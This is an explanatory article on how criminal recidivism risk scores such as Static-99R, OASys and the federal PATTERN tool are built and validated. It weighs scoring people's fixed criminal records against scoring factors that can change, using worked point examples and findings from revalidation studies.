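# How Automated Risk Assessment Should Represent People's Capacity to Change

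## What a risk score is and where change can enter it

A recidivism risk score estimates how likely a person with a criminal record is to offend again. Courts, prisons and parole boards use these scores to decide whom to hold, release or watch closely. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a Louisiana prison, had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment when officials cancelled his parole hearing because of his score. He said they told him that nothing he did could change it. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported his case in 2025, the year after Louisiana barred prisoners from going before its parole board unless the state's tool rated them low risk. Whether and how a score should reflect changes in a person depends a good deal on how the scores work.

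A risk assessment tool is a fixed procedure that produces a score. Judges in most US states consult one when they set bail or pass sentence, and prison staff use others to judge the threat a prisoner poses to the people around him (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023, *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*). *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) reviewed 35 states whose parole boards still decide on releases and found that most of the boards look at a score at some point. In England and Wales, the prison and probation service uses two tools almost everywhere. The short one draws mainly on the criminal record, while the long one also covers a person's circumstances and helps staff set the level of supervision (Howard and Dixon, 2013, *Identifying change in the likelihood of violent recidivism*). Private companies supply most of the tools that American state governments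 use (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools*). Employers who check criminal records also have to judge the risk an applicant poses, though some use a plain cutoff, such as no conviction in the past seven years, instead of a score.

### How the points add up

Most of these tools are fairly simple, and a person could score many of them by hand. Here is an invented example with five items.

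| Fact about the person | Points |
|---|---|
| First arrest before age 18 | 2 |
| Three or more convictions | 3 |
| Parole revoked at least once | 2 |
| No job at present | 1 |
| Alcohol misuse in the past six months | 2 |

The designers then need a record of what happened to people with each total. Suppose they followed 1,000 people for three years after release.

| Total points | People | New arrest within three years | Rate |
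|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 4 to 6 | 300 | 120 | 40% |
| 7 to 10 | 200 | 130 | 65% |

A man who was first arrested at 16 and has four convictions, no parole revocations, no job and a drinking problem scores eight points, which the tool converts to a 65% risk. If he finds work and stays off alcohol for six months, he drops to five points and 40%. A second man, identical except for one revoked parole, starts at ten points. The same changes bring him to seven, which is still 65%. If the designers had left out the last two rows, neither man could have lowered his total.

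The 40% figure may not apply to the first man after his improvement, because it comes from people who had four to six points on the day they left prison. To find out whether people who come down from eight to five reoffend as rarely as people who were at five all along, researchers have to follow them and count how many reoffend.

Real tools take their weights from data. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a bail tool, was built from 1.5 million case records from about 300 jurisdictions. It rates a defendant's chance of committing a new crime before trial by assigning up to 13 points: three for a pending charge, two for being 22 or younger, two for any earlier sentence to incarceration, and the rest for past convictions and recent missed court dates. Court staff convert the total to a scale from one to six.

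### Base rate, calibration and AUC

Of the 1,000 people in the invented example, 350 had a new arrest. That 35% is the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome, and it is the best estimate of a person's risk when we know only that he belongs to the group. A score is useful to the extent that it changes that estimate. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a tool for people who have already committed a violent offense, sometimes changes it very little. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) reviews data on 608 such people, of whom 192, or 31.6%, committed further violence. The tool sorts people into nine categories, and the rate in the middle one was 35%, so a court that hears a man is in that category learns almost nothing new about his risk.

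A risk score is calibrated when predicted rates match observed rates, so about 40% of people scored at 40% reoffend. Suppose another state uses the invented table, but its people reoffend half as often in every band (10%, 20% and 32.5%). The table's rates are then twice the actual rates, although higher scores still go with more arrests.

AUC measures only that ordering. Draw one person at random from the 350 with a new arrest and one from the 650 without. In 54% of such pairs the person with the new arrest sits in the higher band, in 31% the two share a band, and in 15% the order is wrong. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the state that borrowed the table the AUC would slip only to 0.66, so a decent AUC is no guarantee that the percentages are right. (Studies that follow people over time often report the C index, a relative of the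 AUC that also checks whether those who reoffended sooner had higher scores.)

A risk score can be well calibrated and still miss reform. Suppose that 100 of the 300 people in the middle band have changed and reoffend at 20%, while the other 200 reoffend at 50%. That makes 20 new arrests in the first group and 100 in the second, or 120 out of 300, which is the 40% the table predicts. The tool is calibrated for the band, but its estimate is too high for the people who changed and too low for everyone else.

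Imrey and Dawid distinguish three things that people tend to confuse when they talk about "risk": the rate among people with the same score, one person's own chance, and what that person later does. The rate is only the average of the individual chances. Even knowing a person's chance doesn't tell us what they will do, just as knowing that a coin has a 50% chance of landing tails doesn't tell us how the next flip will land. Experts made the same point to ProPublica about parole, saying that a tool may accurately predict that 40 of 100 people will reoffend without identifying which 40.

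Some critics have gone further. In a 2007 paper, Hart and colleagues calculated that the margin of error for a person in that middle category of the violence tool ran from 3% to 91%, and concluded that results for individuals were close to meaningless. Imrey and Dawid reply that the formula gives a margin for a group's rate and cannot give one for a single member. Estimating how widely individual chances vary within a band requires data or assumptions about how its members differ. Their reply seems right, and it answers the charge that the tools are useless, but it doesn't show that the people within a band are alike.

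### Arrests in place of offenses

The invented table counts arrests because nobody has a count of offenses. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (2020) explains that offending is not directly observable, so designers build and test their models on rearrest, reconviction or reincarceration. The bail tool's 2016 sheet gave the predicted outcome as "new criminal activity", but the sheet from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives it as "new criminal arrest", which is what the data contain.

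How much this matters depends on how evenly the police catch people. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood itself has little effect on behavior, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offenses to build up the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to the model therefore makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending.

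Zilka and colleagues estimated the size of the distortion. They took arrest records from Harris County, Texas, used two national surveys to estimate how many offenses had never led to an arrest, and assigned a share of those offenses to the people in the records. Four tools now in use gave Black people scores 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher than those of White people with similar arrest records. When the researchers instead compared people with similar estimated offending, the gap grew to between 4.5 and 11 points. The exact figures depend on the assumptions used to simulate some of the offenses, but the gap is in the direction that uneven policing would produce.

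Designers can instead predict only violent crime, where arrest may track behavior better. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) points out that this leaves them with less data, because violent arrests are much rarer than arrests of any kind. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest for a violent crime also varies with the circumstances, including the offender's race.

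Desistance, the process by which a person stops offending, appears in these data only as a period with no new entries. A man who has stopped offending but lives where police often search people may be arrested and counted as a recidivist, while one who keeps offending without being caught will look reformed.

### Fixed facts, changing facts, and risk at a given moment

Two of the five items in the invented table can stop applying to a person. Researchers call predictors that can change dynamic factors, and they separate "stable" ones such as impulsivity, which shift over months or years, from "acute" ones such as drug use, which can shift within a day. The other three items are static factors, such as a first arrest at 16, which no effort by the person can undo. Bonta and Andrews (2007), in *Risk-Need-Responsivity Model for Offender Assessment and Rehabilitation*, observe that static factors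 can only move toward higher risk, because convictions accumulate. Age is harder to classify because it changes without any effort by the person. On the bail tool, turning 23 takes two points off a person's score for any later arrest.

The same split gives "high risk" two meanings. Douglas and Skeem (2005), in *Violence Risk Assessment*, distinguish risk status, a person's standing relative to other people, from risk state, that person's likelihood of violence at a given time. Two men with identical records, one sober for a year and the other drinking again since last week, have the same status on the fixed record, but their states may differ greatly. A judge choosing between prison and probation may want to know status, while a probation officer deciding whether to visit someone this week needs to know state.

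An item on a risk score can change without the person's risk changing. Douglas and Skeem use drinking as the example. If alcohol loosens a man's self-control and that leads to violence, drinking less will make him less violent. If he drinks mainly because he spends his evenings with violent friends, the drinking is only a marker, and he can quit without lowering his risk. In both cases, quitting takes two points off his score in the invented table. Douglas and Skeem call a dynamic factor "causal" only if a change in it predicts a change in the likelihood of violence, and hardly anyone had tested for this when they wrote.

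### From judgment to case management

Bonta (1996), in *Risk-Needs Assessment and Treatment Inquiry*, sorted assessment methods into three "generations", and later writers added a fourth. Histories of the field now usually follow this scheme.

For much of the twentieth century, officers, psychologists and psychiatrists relied on clinical judgment, combining the facts in their heads and giving an opinion. From the 1970s, agencies turned to fixed actuarial formulas, based mostly on criminal history because they had that on file. Bonta and Andrews cite repeated reviews in which the formulas predicted better than the experts, but they criticize the formulas for what they left out. An item such as "history of drug abuse" counts against a person permanently, even if he has given up drugs, so the score on most of these scales can only stay level or rise, though a few scales include some items that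 can lower it.

Tools that assess a person's needs as well as their criminal record began to appear around 1980. The best known, the Level of Service Inventory-Revised, has 54 yes-or-no items. Ten cover criminal history, and the rest cover matters such as work, family and companions, some of which can improve. The newest tools, including a 2004 successor to that inventory, link the assessment to a treatment plan and to monitoring throughout the case.

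This account of steady progress comes from Andrews and Bonta, who co-authored both inventories. *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) gives a less favorable account, in which many of the changeable items predicted less well than the fixed ones, and agencies wanted them because they pointed to something staff could treat. The older type is also still in use. The bail tool, first released decades after the needs inventories, uses only age, the current charge and the record. Structured professional judgment, in which an expert works through a fixed list of factors and then forms a view without adding them up, falls outside this scheme.

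### Where reform can show

In any of these designs, reform can affect the decision in three ways. One is through the passing of time. On the bail tool's scale for missing court, a single missed hearing adds two points for the first two years and one point after that. A designer could go further and lower the estimate with time offense-free, the time a person has spent in the community without a recorded new offense. The estimate would then follow the hazard, which is the chance of a new offense in the next short period among people who have had none so far.

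Change can also enter a risk score through the tool's items. This requires dynamic factors, which are items that can change, and reassessment, which means scoring the same person again later with current information. The difference between the two scores is a change score. If staff score the person only once, the result cannot reflect later change, even if the tool includes dynamic factors.

The last way change can enter is through a person with the authority to override the score. A parole board can hear about things no item covers. It can also be stricter than recommended. Wang found that boards in Alabama and West Virginia granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended, every month for a year.

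People disagree about which of these ways to rely on. Some would score the fixed record, because it predicts well, costs little and is hard to fake. Others would score what can change and keep rescoring, so that the estimate changes as the person does. A third group would give old offenses less weight over time, because years without a new one are the best evidence of reform. And some would not use a score to identify reform at all, because a group's rate cannot show whether one member has changed.

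## The case for scoring the fixed record

Vernon Quinsey, Grant Harris, Marnie Rice and Catherine Cormier, who created the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, wanted formulas to replace expert opinion altogether. Their formula uses a person's history, including his mental health, family and drinking as well as his crimes. Designers of later tools cut the list to little more than age and criminal record, and some computer scientists now argue that a few such facts predict about as well as far more complex models. On this view, a person's past is the best evidence of what he will do, and asking how he is doing now adds little.

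### How one tool reaches its score

Static-99R estimates the risk of a new sexual offense among men who have already committed one. The *STATIC-99R Coding Form* has ten items, most of which an evaluator can fill in from files.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age at release | 18 to 34: 1; 35 to 39: 0; 40 to 59: −1; 60 or older: −3 |
| Ever lived with a lover for two years | Yes: 0; no: 1 |
| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the index offense | 1 |
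| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | 1 |
| Earlier sexual offenses | 0 to 3, by number of charges or convictions |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | 1 |
| Any conviction for a non-contact sexual offense | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | 1 |
| Any male victim | 1 |

A man leaves prison at 42, having never lived with a partner. He has one earlier conviction for assault and one for a sexual offense, and his latest victim was a woman he did not know. On the STATIC-99R, his age takes off a point. Never having lived with a partner, the assault and the earlier sexual offense add one point each, and he gets two more because his latest victim was both unrelated to him and a stranger. He scores 4, which an older copy of the *STATIC-99R Coding Form* labels "moderate-high". If he had left prison at 60 with the same record, he would have scored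 2, or "moderate-low".

Karl Hanson, a psychologist who co-wrote the original Static-99, thinks that covering the relevant facts matters more than how a formula combines them, which is one reason whole-number points are good enough. In *Declaration of R. Karl Hanson*, a statement for a lawsuit over Michigan's sex offender registry, Hanson (2023) puts the average rate of new sexual offenses at 5% to 15% after five years. He writes that accepted tools can separate people with a five-year rate of 0.7% from people with a rate of 49%. In *Testing the Static 99r as a risk screen*, Sandbukt, Skardhamar and colleagues (2020) followed 858 people in Norway for about six years after release. Those with higher scores reoffended more often, but only 29 people reoffended, too few to judge the tool's ten items separately.

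### Cheap, quick and hard to fake

California's prison system chose a record-only tool largely because it lacked information on matters such as education and drug use for many prisoners, according to San Quentin News' *2 studies help CDCR judge inmate risk level*. It borrowed a model from Washington State that needed only static items. Researchers fitted the model to data on 103,603 people released in 2002–03 and finished in about four months. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA)* lists the tool as having 22 items, no interview and no cost, since a computer can do the scoring. The score estimates the chance of a felony arrest within three years.

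Tools that track needs take more upkeep. Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi, which has 20 static and 23 dynamic items, and staff are supposed to reassess every prisoner every six months. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, found that most prisoners waited longer, and that complete assessments were reliably on file only near the end of a sentence. Outdated ratings can be worse than none. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated* examined Australian women in prison for serious violence, using the HCR-20, a guide to professional judgment. Its history scale was related to later violence, but the guide as a whole was not a significant predictor. The sample was small, and the researchers suspect that the changeable ratings, unlike the history ratings, were out of date by the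 time the women left prison.

Raters should also agree more easily on a man's number of convictions than on his attitude. Morgan, Kroner and Mills (2012), in *Re-entry*, followed 133 men on parole in Texas and found that agreement between raters was unstable. Ratings of changeable factors added nothing to the predictions from static ones. The researchers had hoped for 318 men, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

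In the same study, the Texas parolees' own reports about their problems predicted who would fail, which is some evidence against the claim that needs are too easy to fake. The concern is that a man who wants parole has good reason to say he has stopped drinking, but cannot hide a conviction. However, these parolees were talking to researchers, and presumably had less to gain from lying than they would have had before a parole board.

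Records contain mistakes too. The California Office of the Inspector General (2011) found flaws in how the department had implemented its tool, which helped decide who qualified for a kind of parole that officials could not revoke. But a prisoner can at least check a list of convictions for errors against court papers.

### Does the record already contain past needs?

Suppose two men have both drunk heavily for ten years. One has six convictions for drunken fights and the other has none. The first man's record already reflects his drinking. A formula that counts convictions and then adds points for drinking counts his problem twice. It also penalizes the second man for drinking that has apparently not led him to commit crimes so far, or at least none he was convicted of. If the designer fitted the weights to data, the weight for drinking would shrink once the formula included convictions.

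Some fixed items probably stand in for needs. *Toward a new tool for risk-assessment*, a study of men in voluntary treatment over child sexual abuse material, describes marital status as a proxy for relationship skills, which can improve. The Static-99R item on living with a partner looks similar.

Quinsey himself helped to produce some of the best evidence on both sides. In 1997 he and Edward Zamble compared men who had returned to crime after release with men who had not. According to Morgan and colleagues, differences in schooling and housing disappeared once the analysis took account of age and criminal history, as the argument predicts, but differences in substance abuse, anger and loneliness remained. The study was retrospective, so men who had reoffended may have remembered their troubles more readily than men who had not.

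*Assessing the Dimensional Structure and Measurement Invariance of STABLE-2007 Scores* studied men on parole for sexual crimes in California and found moderate evidence that their antisocial traits and atypical sexual interests, as rated on a scale of changeable needs, were distinct from what Static-99R measures. This makes it harder to argue that the fixed record already captures everything, although a distinct measure is not necessarily a useful predictor.

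The argument is strongest for long-standing needs that staff measure once, at the same time as the record. It is much weaker for a man who stopped drinking last spring, because his record looks the same as that of a man who still drinks.

### Short models against elaborate ones

The best-known support from machine learning comes from *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2020). They used data on 1,954 people from Broward County, Florida, and 250,778 from Kentucky, with about 40 facts on each person, nearly all from the criminal record. They built some models too complex for a person to follow and others that a judge could read. They compared these with the Public Safety Assessment, a bail tool, and in Broward also with COMPAS, a commercial tool whose inputs include education, work and substance abuse.

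Their shortest models are points tables with three lines. In Broward, a person gets one point for being 31 or younger, one for four or more earlier misdemeanor charges, and one for any charge in the past three years. In Kentucky, a person gets one point on reaching two earlier arrests, another at three and a third at five. In both places, the predicted chance of reoffending within two years is 1/(1 + e^(2 − points)), which gives 12% for no points, 27% for one, 50% for two and 73% for three.

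These AUCs are for any new offense within two years, defined as a new charge in Broward and a new charge that ended in conviction in Kentucky.

| Model | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| Best complex model | 0.670 | 0.759 |
| Best readable model | 0.664 | 0.751 |
| Three-line points table | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Public Safety Assessment | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | 0.631 | no scores |

The best interpretable models come within a hundredth of the complex ones, and a model with three lines of arithmetic predicts nearly as well as COMPAS. Wang and colleagues conclude that leaving out dynamic factors need not hurt prediction, and that unnecessary items add data-entry errors and chances for bias.

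However, they left those factors out because their data did not include them, so they could not test what a measure of current drinking or employment would add to a well-fitted model. Their models may also have beaten COMPAS largely because the researchers fitted and tested them in the same county. When Wang and colleagues fitted models in Kentucky and tested them in Broward, using only facts recorded in both places, the AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.62, all below COMPAS's 0.631.

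Later work mostly confirms that simple models are enough. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) still cites a 2018 result by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, whose formula matched COMPAS's accuracy of roughly 65% using only two facts. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on courts and algorithms, finds that criminal risk tools typically use few predictors and rarely use advanced machine learning.

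In Catalonia, Singh and Castillo tested their models on 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of reoffenders and the share of non-reoffenders that a model classifies correctly. A simple points model and a much more complex one both reached about 70%, while the model in use reached 55%. But both new models could draw on all 43 items, so the test is evidence for simple formulas, not for relying on fixed facts.

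Singh and Castillo also collected 78 points models with nearly equal accuracy. The weights on static and dynamic items varied widely, yet two models picked at random made the same prediction about whether a person would reoffend about 91% of the time. This suggests that the items overlap a good deal, as people who favor the record would expect. It also means that a designer may lose little accuracy by choosing a model that gives weight to progress. Singh and Castillo allowed no negative weights, so that progress could never raise a score, though it might not lower one either, since a weight could be zero.

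### What the view implies about reform

A record-only score can fall over time. In Broward, a man with five earlier misdemeanor charges who is charged again at 30, a year after his last charge, has three points and a 73% risk. If he is instead charged at 38, after three years without a charge, he has one point and a 27% risk. In Kentucky, however, a man with five earlier arrests stays at 73% for life. Wang and colleagues class all their items except current age as static, but the item on recent charges also stops counting with time.

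Items from a person's record can matter a great deal. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) used machine learning to predict who would return to jail. More than 80% of the 100 people at highest predicted risk had left jail within the past 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else.

Supporters of scoring the fixed record tend to treat most other signs of change as noise. If one officer rates a man's attitude as poor in March and another rates it as fair in June, the man may have improved or the officers may judge differently. Real change also seems to be limited. *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry* (Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin, 2024) found only small changes in repeated ratings of 4,736 people under supervision in Iowa.

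A judge who believes that a person has reformed can still adjust the result. Wang and colleagues point out that whole-number points make this easy, and give the hypothetical example of subtracting three points for drug treatment to offset four for past drug arrests. But the judge would be guessing how much treatment should count, and a fixed formula is meant to remove that kind of guess.

### A record that can only grow

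Scoring only the record seems especially harsh where a score can block parole, because convictions can only accumulate. Defenders of the record reply that a score is meant to predict risk, not reward progress, and that a different instrument should help people change. Singh and Castillo, who want scores to reflect progress, partly agree. They think models that identify which interventions lower risk should guide rehabilitation, rather than models that predict what a person's risk would be without help.

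That reply works only while the record still predicts outcomes. *The Predictive Validity of the SAPROF-SO for Success on Supervised Release* studied people leaving a secure treatment center for sexual offenders, whose criminal history items typically described behavior from two decades earlier. Their Static-99R scores predicted new sexual offenses poorly and did not predict who would lose their release. A rating of each person's strengths did better. Most of the group had similar, above-average Static-99R scores and the margins of error were wide, so chance may partly explain the weak results. Even so, an old record seems to be a poor guide to which members of a high-scoring group have changed.

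According to the California Megan's Law Website, Static-99's own rules exclude some people who are arrested for a non-sexual offense after more than ten years in the community without a sexual or serious violent offense. Evaluators should not score them.

A recent record can also be uninformative. In data from one sentencing experiment, *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) found that defendants' prior history did not predict reoffending. A language model that compared the defendants still relied mainly on that history.

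### Past policing in the score

A record reflects what the police did as well as what the person did. On Static-99R, six earlier charges for sexual offenses add three points even if none led to a conviction. Designers can respond by counting only convictions, as Wang and colleagues did in Kentucky. This keeps people from getting points for charges that a court rejected, but uneven policing still affects the count because people must be caught before they can be convicted. Counting only convictions also shrinks the sample, which in Broward would have fallen from 1,954 people to 1,297.

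Wang and colleagues also argue that judges and sentencing guidelines already rely on the same records, so abolishing the tools would not remove the problem. They checked their best readable model in Kentucky and found AUCs of 0.742 for Black people and 0.751 for White people, with similar calibration. These results are reassuring about errors in predicting convictions, but they cannot reveal uneven policing, because the outcome comes from the same police and courts as the predictors. If officers stop one group more often, its members will have longer records and more new convictions, and the model will look accurate for them.

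Defenders of short tools have a stronger argument when they say that adding an item, such as a person's neighborhood, can make a score worse at predicting offending. But leaving out a bad item doesn't correct the arrest and conviction data that the score still uses.

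## The case for scoring what can change

After a prison puts a man through drug treatment, its staff want to know whether he has become less of a risk. Bonta and Andrews objected that the early formulas couldn't measure this because they relied on age and convictions, which treatment doesn't change. They argued that a score used to choose treatment or decide when someone can leave has to fall when the person improves and rise when he gets worse.

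People who favor scoring the fixed record reply that needs such as drinking, work and attitudes add little once a formula includes convictions. Howard and Dixon agree that research reviews give only modest support for adding these needs, but they point out that most of the studies measured them once and then followed people for months or years. A man who gave up drinking a month after the interview would still have counted as a drinker when the researchers checked for new offenses.

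Another argument for scoring what can change is legitimacy. The criminologist Shadd Maruna, whom Howard and Dixon quote, thinks prisoners will accept an assessment only if it rests at least partly on things they control. That would be a reason to include such items even if they didn't improve accuracy, although it wouldn't justify including items that predict nothing.

### Risk, need and responsivity

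One of the three principles in Andrews and Bonta's model of treatment, the risk principle, is to give the most intensive help to the people most likely to reoffend. One reason is to avoid wasting places, and another is that intensive programs can do harm. *The Importance of Dynamic Risk Factors for First Time Juvenile Offenders* (Truijens, Tram and Caceres-Licos, 2021) cites evidence that low-risk young people offend more after such programs, perhaps because they make friends there who are already in trouble.

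The need principle is to treat "criminogenic needs", which are dynamic factors whose changes are associated with changes in the chance of recidivism. A prisoner may also need dental care, but nobody expects that to reduce reoffending. The responsivity principle is to deliver treatment in a way that suits the person's ability and learning style, so a course built around workbooks is a poor choice for a man who can barely read.

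A score based on the fixed record is enough for the risk principle, which requires only a ranking. It doesn't help with the need principle, because the record contains nothing to treat. Defenders of the record suggest that a prison could assess needs separately. The disagreement would then be about whether progress on needs should change the score. Andrews and Bonta think it should. If treating a need lowers a person's risk, a score that ignores the treatment will be too high, but whether treatment lowers risk has to be tested for each need.

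### Four conditions for a causal factor

Howard and Dixon take their test from a 1997 paper by Helena Kraemer and colleagues. An item is a causal dynamic risk factor for violence if it meets four conditions:

1. It correlates with violent reoffending.
2. It comes before the reoffending.
3. It can change.
4. When it changes, the likelihood of violent reoffending changes too.

They applied the test to 196,493 cases of people starting community sentences or supervision after prison in England and Wales. Probation officers had rated each person's problems at the start and, in most cases, again later. The researchers checked police records for new violent offenses.

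Alcohol misuse meets all four conditions. People with worse initial ratings committed more violence, and officers made those ratings before the offenses. The ratings also changed, and lower alcohol scores accounted for about half of the net fall in people's violence scores under supervision. A change in a person's alcohol rating predicted violent reoffending even after the researchers took the first rating into account.

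"Causal" is still a strong word for this link, because nobody assigned people at random to drink less, and a man who cuts down may also have moved in with a partner or stopped seeing violent friends. Drinking could then be the kind of marker that Douglas and Skeem warned about. Howard and Dixon also assumed that a rise and a fall of the same size matter equally. If most of the link came from people who had started drinking heavily again, the ratings would be a good warning of trouble but weak evidence of reform. Howard and Dixon acknowledge that officers may be better at spotting one kind of change than the other.

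Two of the seven changeable items did not pass. One was a yes-or-no rating of whether the person recognizes the impact of his offending. It seldom changed, and when it did, the change predicted nothing. The other, current psychiatric treatment, changed too rarely to be very useful.

### Slow and fast changes

In 2000, Karl Hanson and Andrew Harris separated stable dynamic factors from acute ones in research on sexual offending. Two tools for supervising men who have committed sexual offenses now follow that division, and Lee, Babchishin and colleagues describe both in *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*. STABLE-2007 has 13 items, such as impulsivity and cooperation with supervision. Scoring it usually takes a 90-to-120-minute interview and a file review, and its developers recommend repeating it every six to twelve months. ACUTE-2007 has seven items, such as access to victims and substance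 abuse. Officers are supposed to fill it in at every routine meeting, which adds five to ten minutes.

The theory behind the stable and acute scores is that a lasting weakness makes a person vulnerable, something in his surroundings triggers a reaction, and acute factors strengthen or weaken it. A man with poor impulse control may manage for years, then lose his job and start drinking in the same week. His officer can see from the acute score that the man needs a visit that week. That score is a poor guide to whether he has reformed, because one calm week is little evidence of that. Lasting change should show up mainly in the stable items.

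### The OASys Violence Predictor

Officers in England and Wales made the alcohol ratings on the Offender Assessment System (OASys), the longer of the two tools the service uses. A computer combines some of the answers with the person's age, sex and criminal record to produce the OASys Violence Predictor, a score from 0 to 100. Howard and Dixon list the maximum points for each item.

| Item | Maximum points |
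|---|---|
| Past sanctions for violence | 25 |
| Age | 20 |
| Past sanctions for other offenses | 10 |
| Sex | 5 |
| **Fixed items** | **60** |
| Alcohol misuse | 10 |
| Employability | 6 |
| Temper control | 6 |
| Antisocial attitudes | 6 |
| Accommodation | 4 |
| Current psychiatric treatment | 4 |
| Failure to recognize the impact of offending | 4 |
| **Changeable items** | **40** |

Suppose a man has 45 fixed points, plus eight for alcohol, six for employability, and four each for accommodation, temper and attitudes, for a total of 71. If he solves every one of these problems, his score drops to 45. It can go no lower during his supervision because the service did not update the age item partway through. Someone with the maximum on every item could fall from 100 to 60, which is still more than the 55 points of a person with 15 fixed points and every current problem on the list.

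The 60–40 split came from data on 15,918 first assessments, so it reflects how well each item predicted violence. But as Howard and Dixon point out, the mix of items might have been different if the designers had used repeated ratings, so the split may undervalue the items that change.

On 49,346 other first assessments, the score had an AUC of .74 for violent reoffending, which ranges from homicide to threats, criminal damage and public disorder. For homicide and wounding alone, the AUC was .72. The score predicted reoffending better than both of the fixed-record tools that the researchers compared it with, and rescoring people later improved its predictions slightly. In 2013 the service was using it alongside a companion score for nonviolent reoffending.

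Large falls were probably uncommon. Even the five items that changed most often each changed in only 6% to 15% of successive assessments.

### PATTERN and the First Step Act

Congress wrote the dynamic view into law in the First Step Act of 2018. The act requires federal prisons to reassess each prisoner using factors that include signs of progress, and to give prisoners at every risk level "a meaningful opportunity to reduce their classification". The Justice Department built PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, to do this. It has two scales for each sex, one for general recidivism (any new arrest, apart from minor traffic offenses, or a return to federal prison) and one for arrests for violence. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) lists the points, including those for men's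 general recidivism.

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Age | Under 26: 35; 26 to 29: 28; 30 to 40: 21; 41 to 50: 14; 51 to 60: 7; over 60: 0 |
| Criminal history points, from the sentencing rules | 0 to 40 |
| History of escapes | 0 to 9 |
| History of violence | 0 to 7 |
| Violent current offense | 0 or 5 |
| Conviction for a sexual offense | 0 or 2 |
| Misconduct reports | 0 to 3 |
| Serious misconduct reports | 0 to 3 |
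| Time since last report | 0 to 3 |
| Time since last serious report | Women's scales only |
| Refusal to pay restitution or family support | 0 or 2 |
| Education | 0 to −2 |
| Drug treatment | None despite a need: 0; completed: −2 or −4; no need: −6 |
| Courses completed | 0 to −12 |
| Work programs completed | 0 to −2 |

Men with 5 points or fewer are rated minimum risk, those with 6 to 39 low, those with 40 to 54 medium, and those with more than 54 high.

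GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 audit for Congress, counts 11 of the 15 items as dynamic. That count makes the score sound more flexible than it is. A man who arrives with no diploma and a drug problem can lower his score by at most 20 points through schooling, treatment, courses and work, while his criminal history alone can add 40.

A man arrives at 27 with 11 criminal history points, no diploma, a drug problem and no other points against him. His age adds 28 points and his history adds 32, so he starts at 60, which is high risk. He earns a diploma (−2), finishes residential drug treatment (−4), and completes four courses (−9) and a work program (−1), which brings him to 44, or medium risk. When he turns 30, he loses another seven points and becomes low risk. A second man, identical except for having 13 criminal history points, starts at 68. If he completes everything the scale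 counts, he will reach 48 and stay at medium risk until he is 41.

The level affects time credits, which can move a person to a halfway house, home confinement or supervised release sooner. The law excludes people with certain serious offenses. Everyone else can earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay at minimum or low risk on both scales for two assessments in a row. Prisoners at medium or high risk must petition the warden to use their credits.

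Frank Delorenzo, who was serving 112 months for conspiracy to commit robbery, lowered his risk score from 68 to 55 in a year. He calculated that even if he took every available course, he would reach only medium risk before his release. By March 2024 he had 290 days of credit. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), federal judge Robert Ballou dismissed his petition, noting that he was one point away from medium. Ballou held that the law entitles prisoners to a meaningful chance at a lower classification, not at a shorter sentence. He may well be right about the statute, but moving from high to medium would have done little for Delorenzo, who would still have needed the warden's approval to use his credits.

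### What the revalidations found

The Act requires the Justice Department to review the tool every year. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* lists four reviews. The first, in January 2021, found errors in the scoring and coding, and the department rebuilt the tool. The new version had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79, according to the National Institute of Corrections (2021).

The latest review, from August 2024, covers 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Using each person's last assessment, the AUC for general recidivism within three years was .775 for men and .776 for women. For violent recidivism, it was .770 for men and .745 for women.

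Among the 29,954 men with at least two assessments, 66.5% stayed at the same risk level on the general scale, 30.5% moved to a lower level and 3% moved up. The figures for women were similar. Men's scores fell by an average of 7.5 points, and about a third of that came from getting older. On the men's violence scale, aging accounted for almost half of the fall.

Within three years of release, 35.5% of men who had moved down a risk level had a new arrest or had returned to federal prison, compared with 47.4% of those who stayed at the same level and 64.8% of those who moved up. These groups had different first scores, but the National Institute of Justice also compared people with the same first score and found that each point gained in prison was associated with about 6% higher odds of recidivism. That calculation includes points that people lost by aging, so it does not isolate the effect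 of courses or good behavior.

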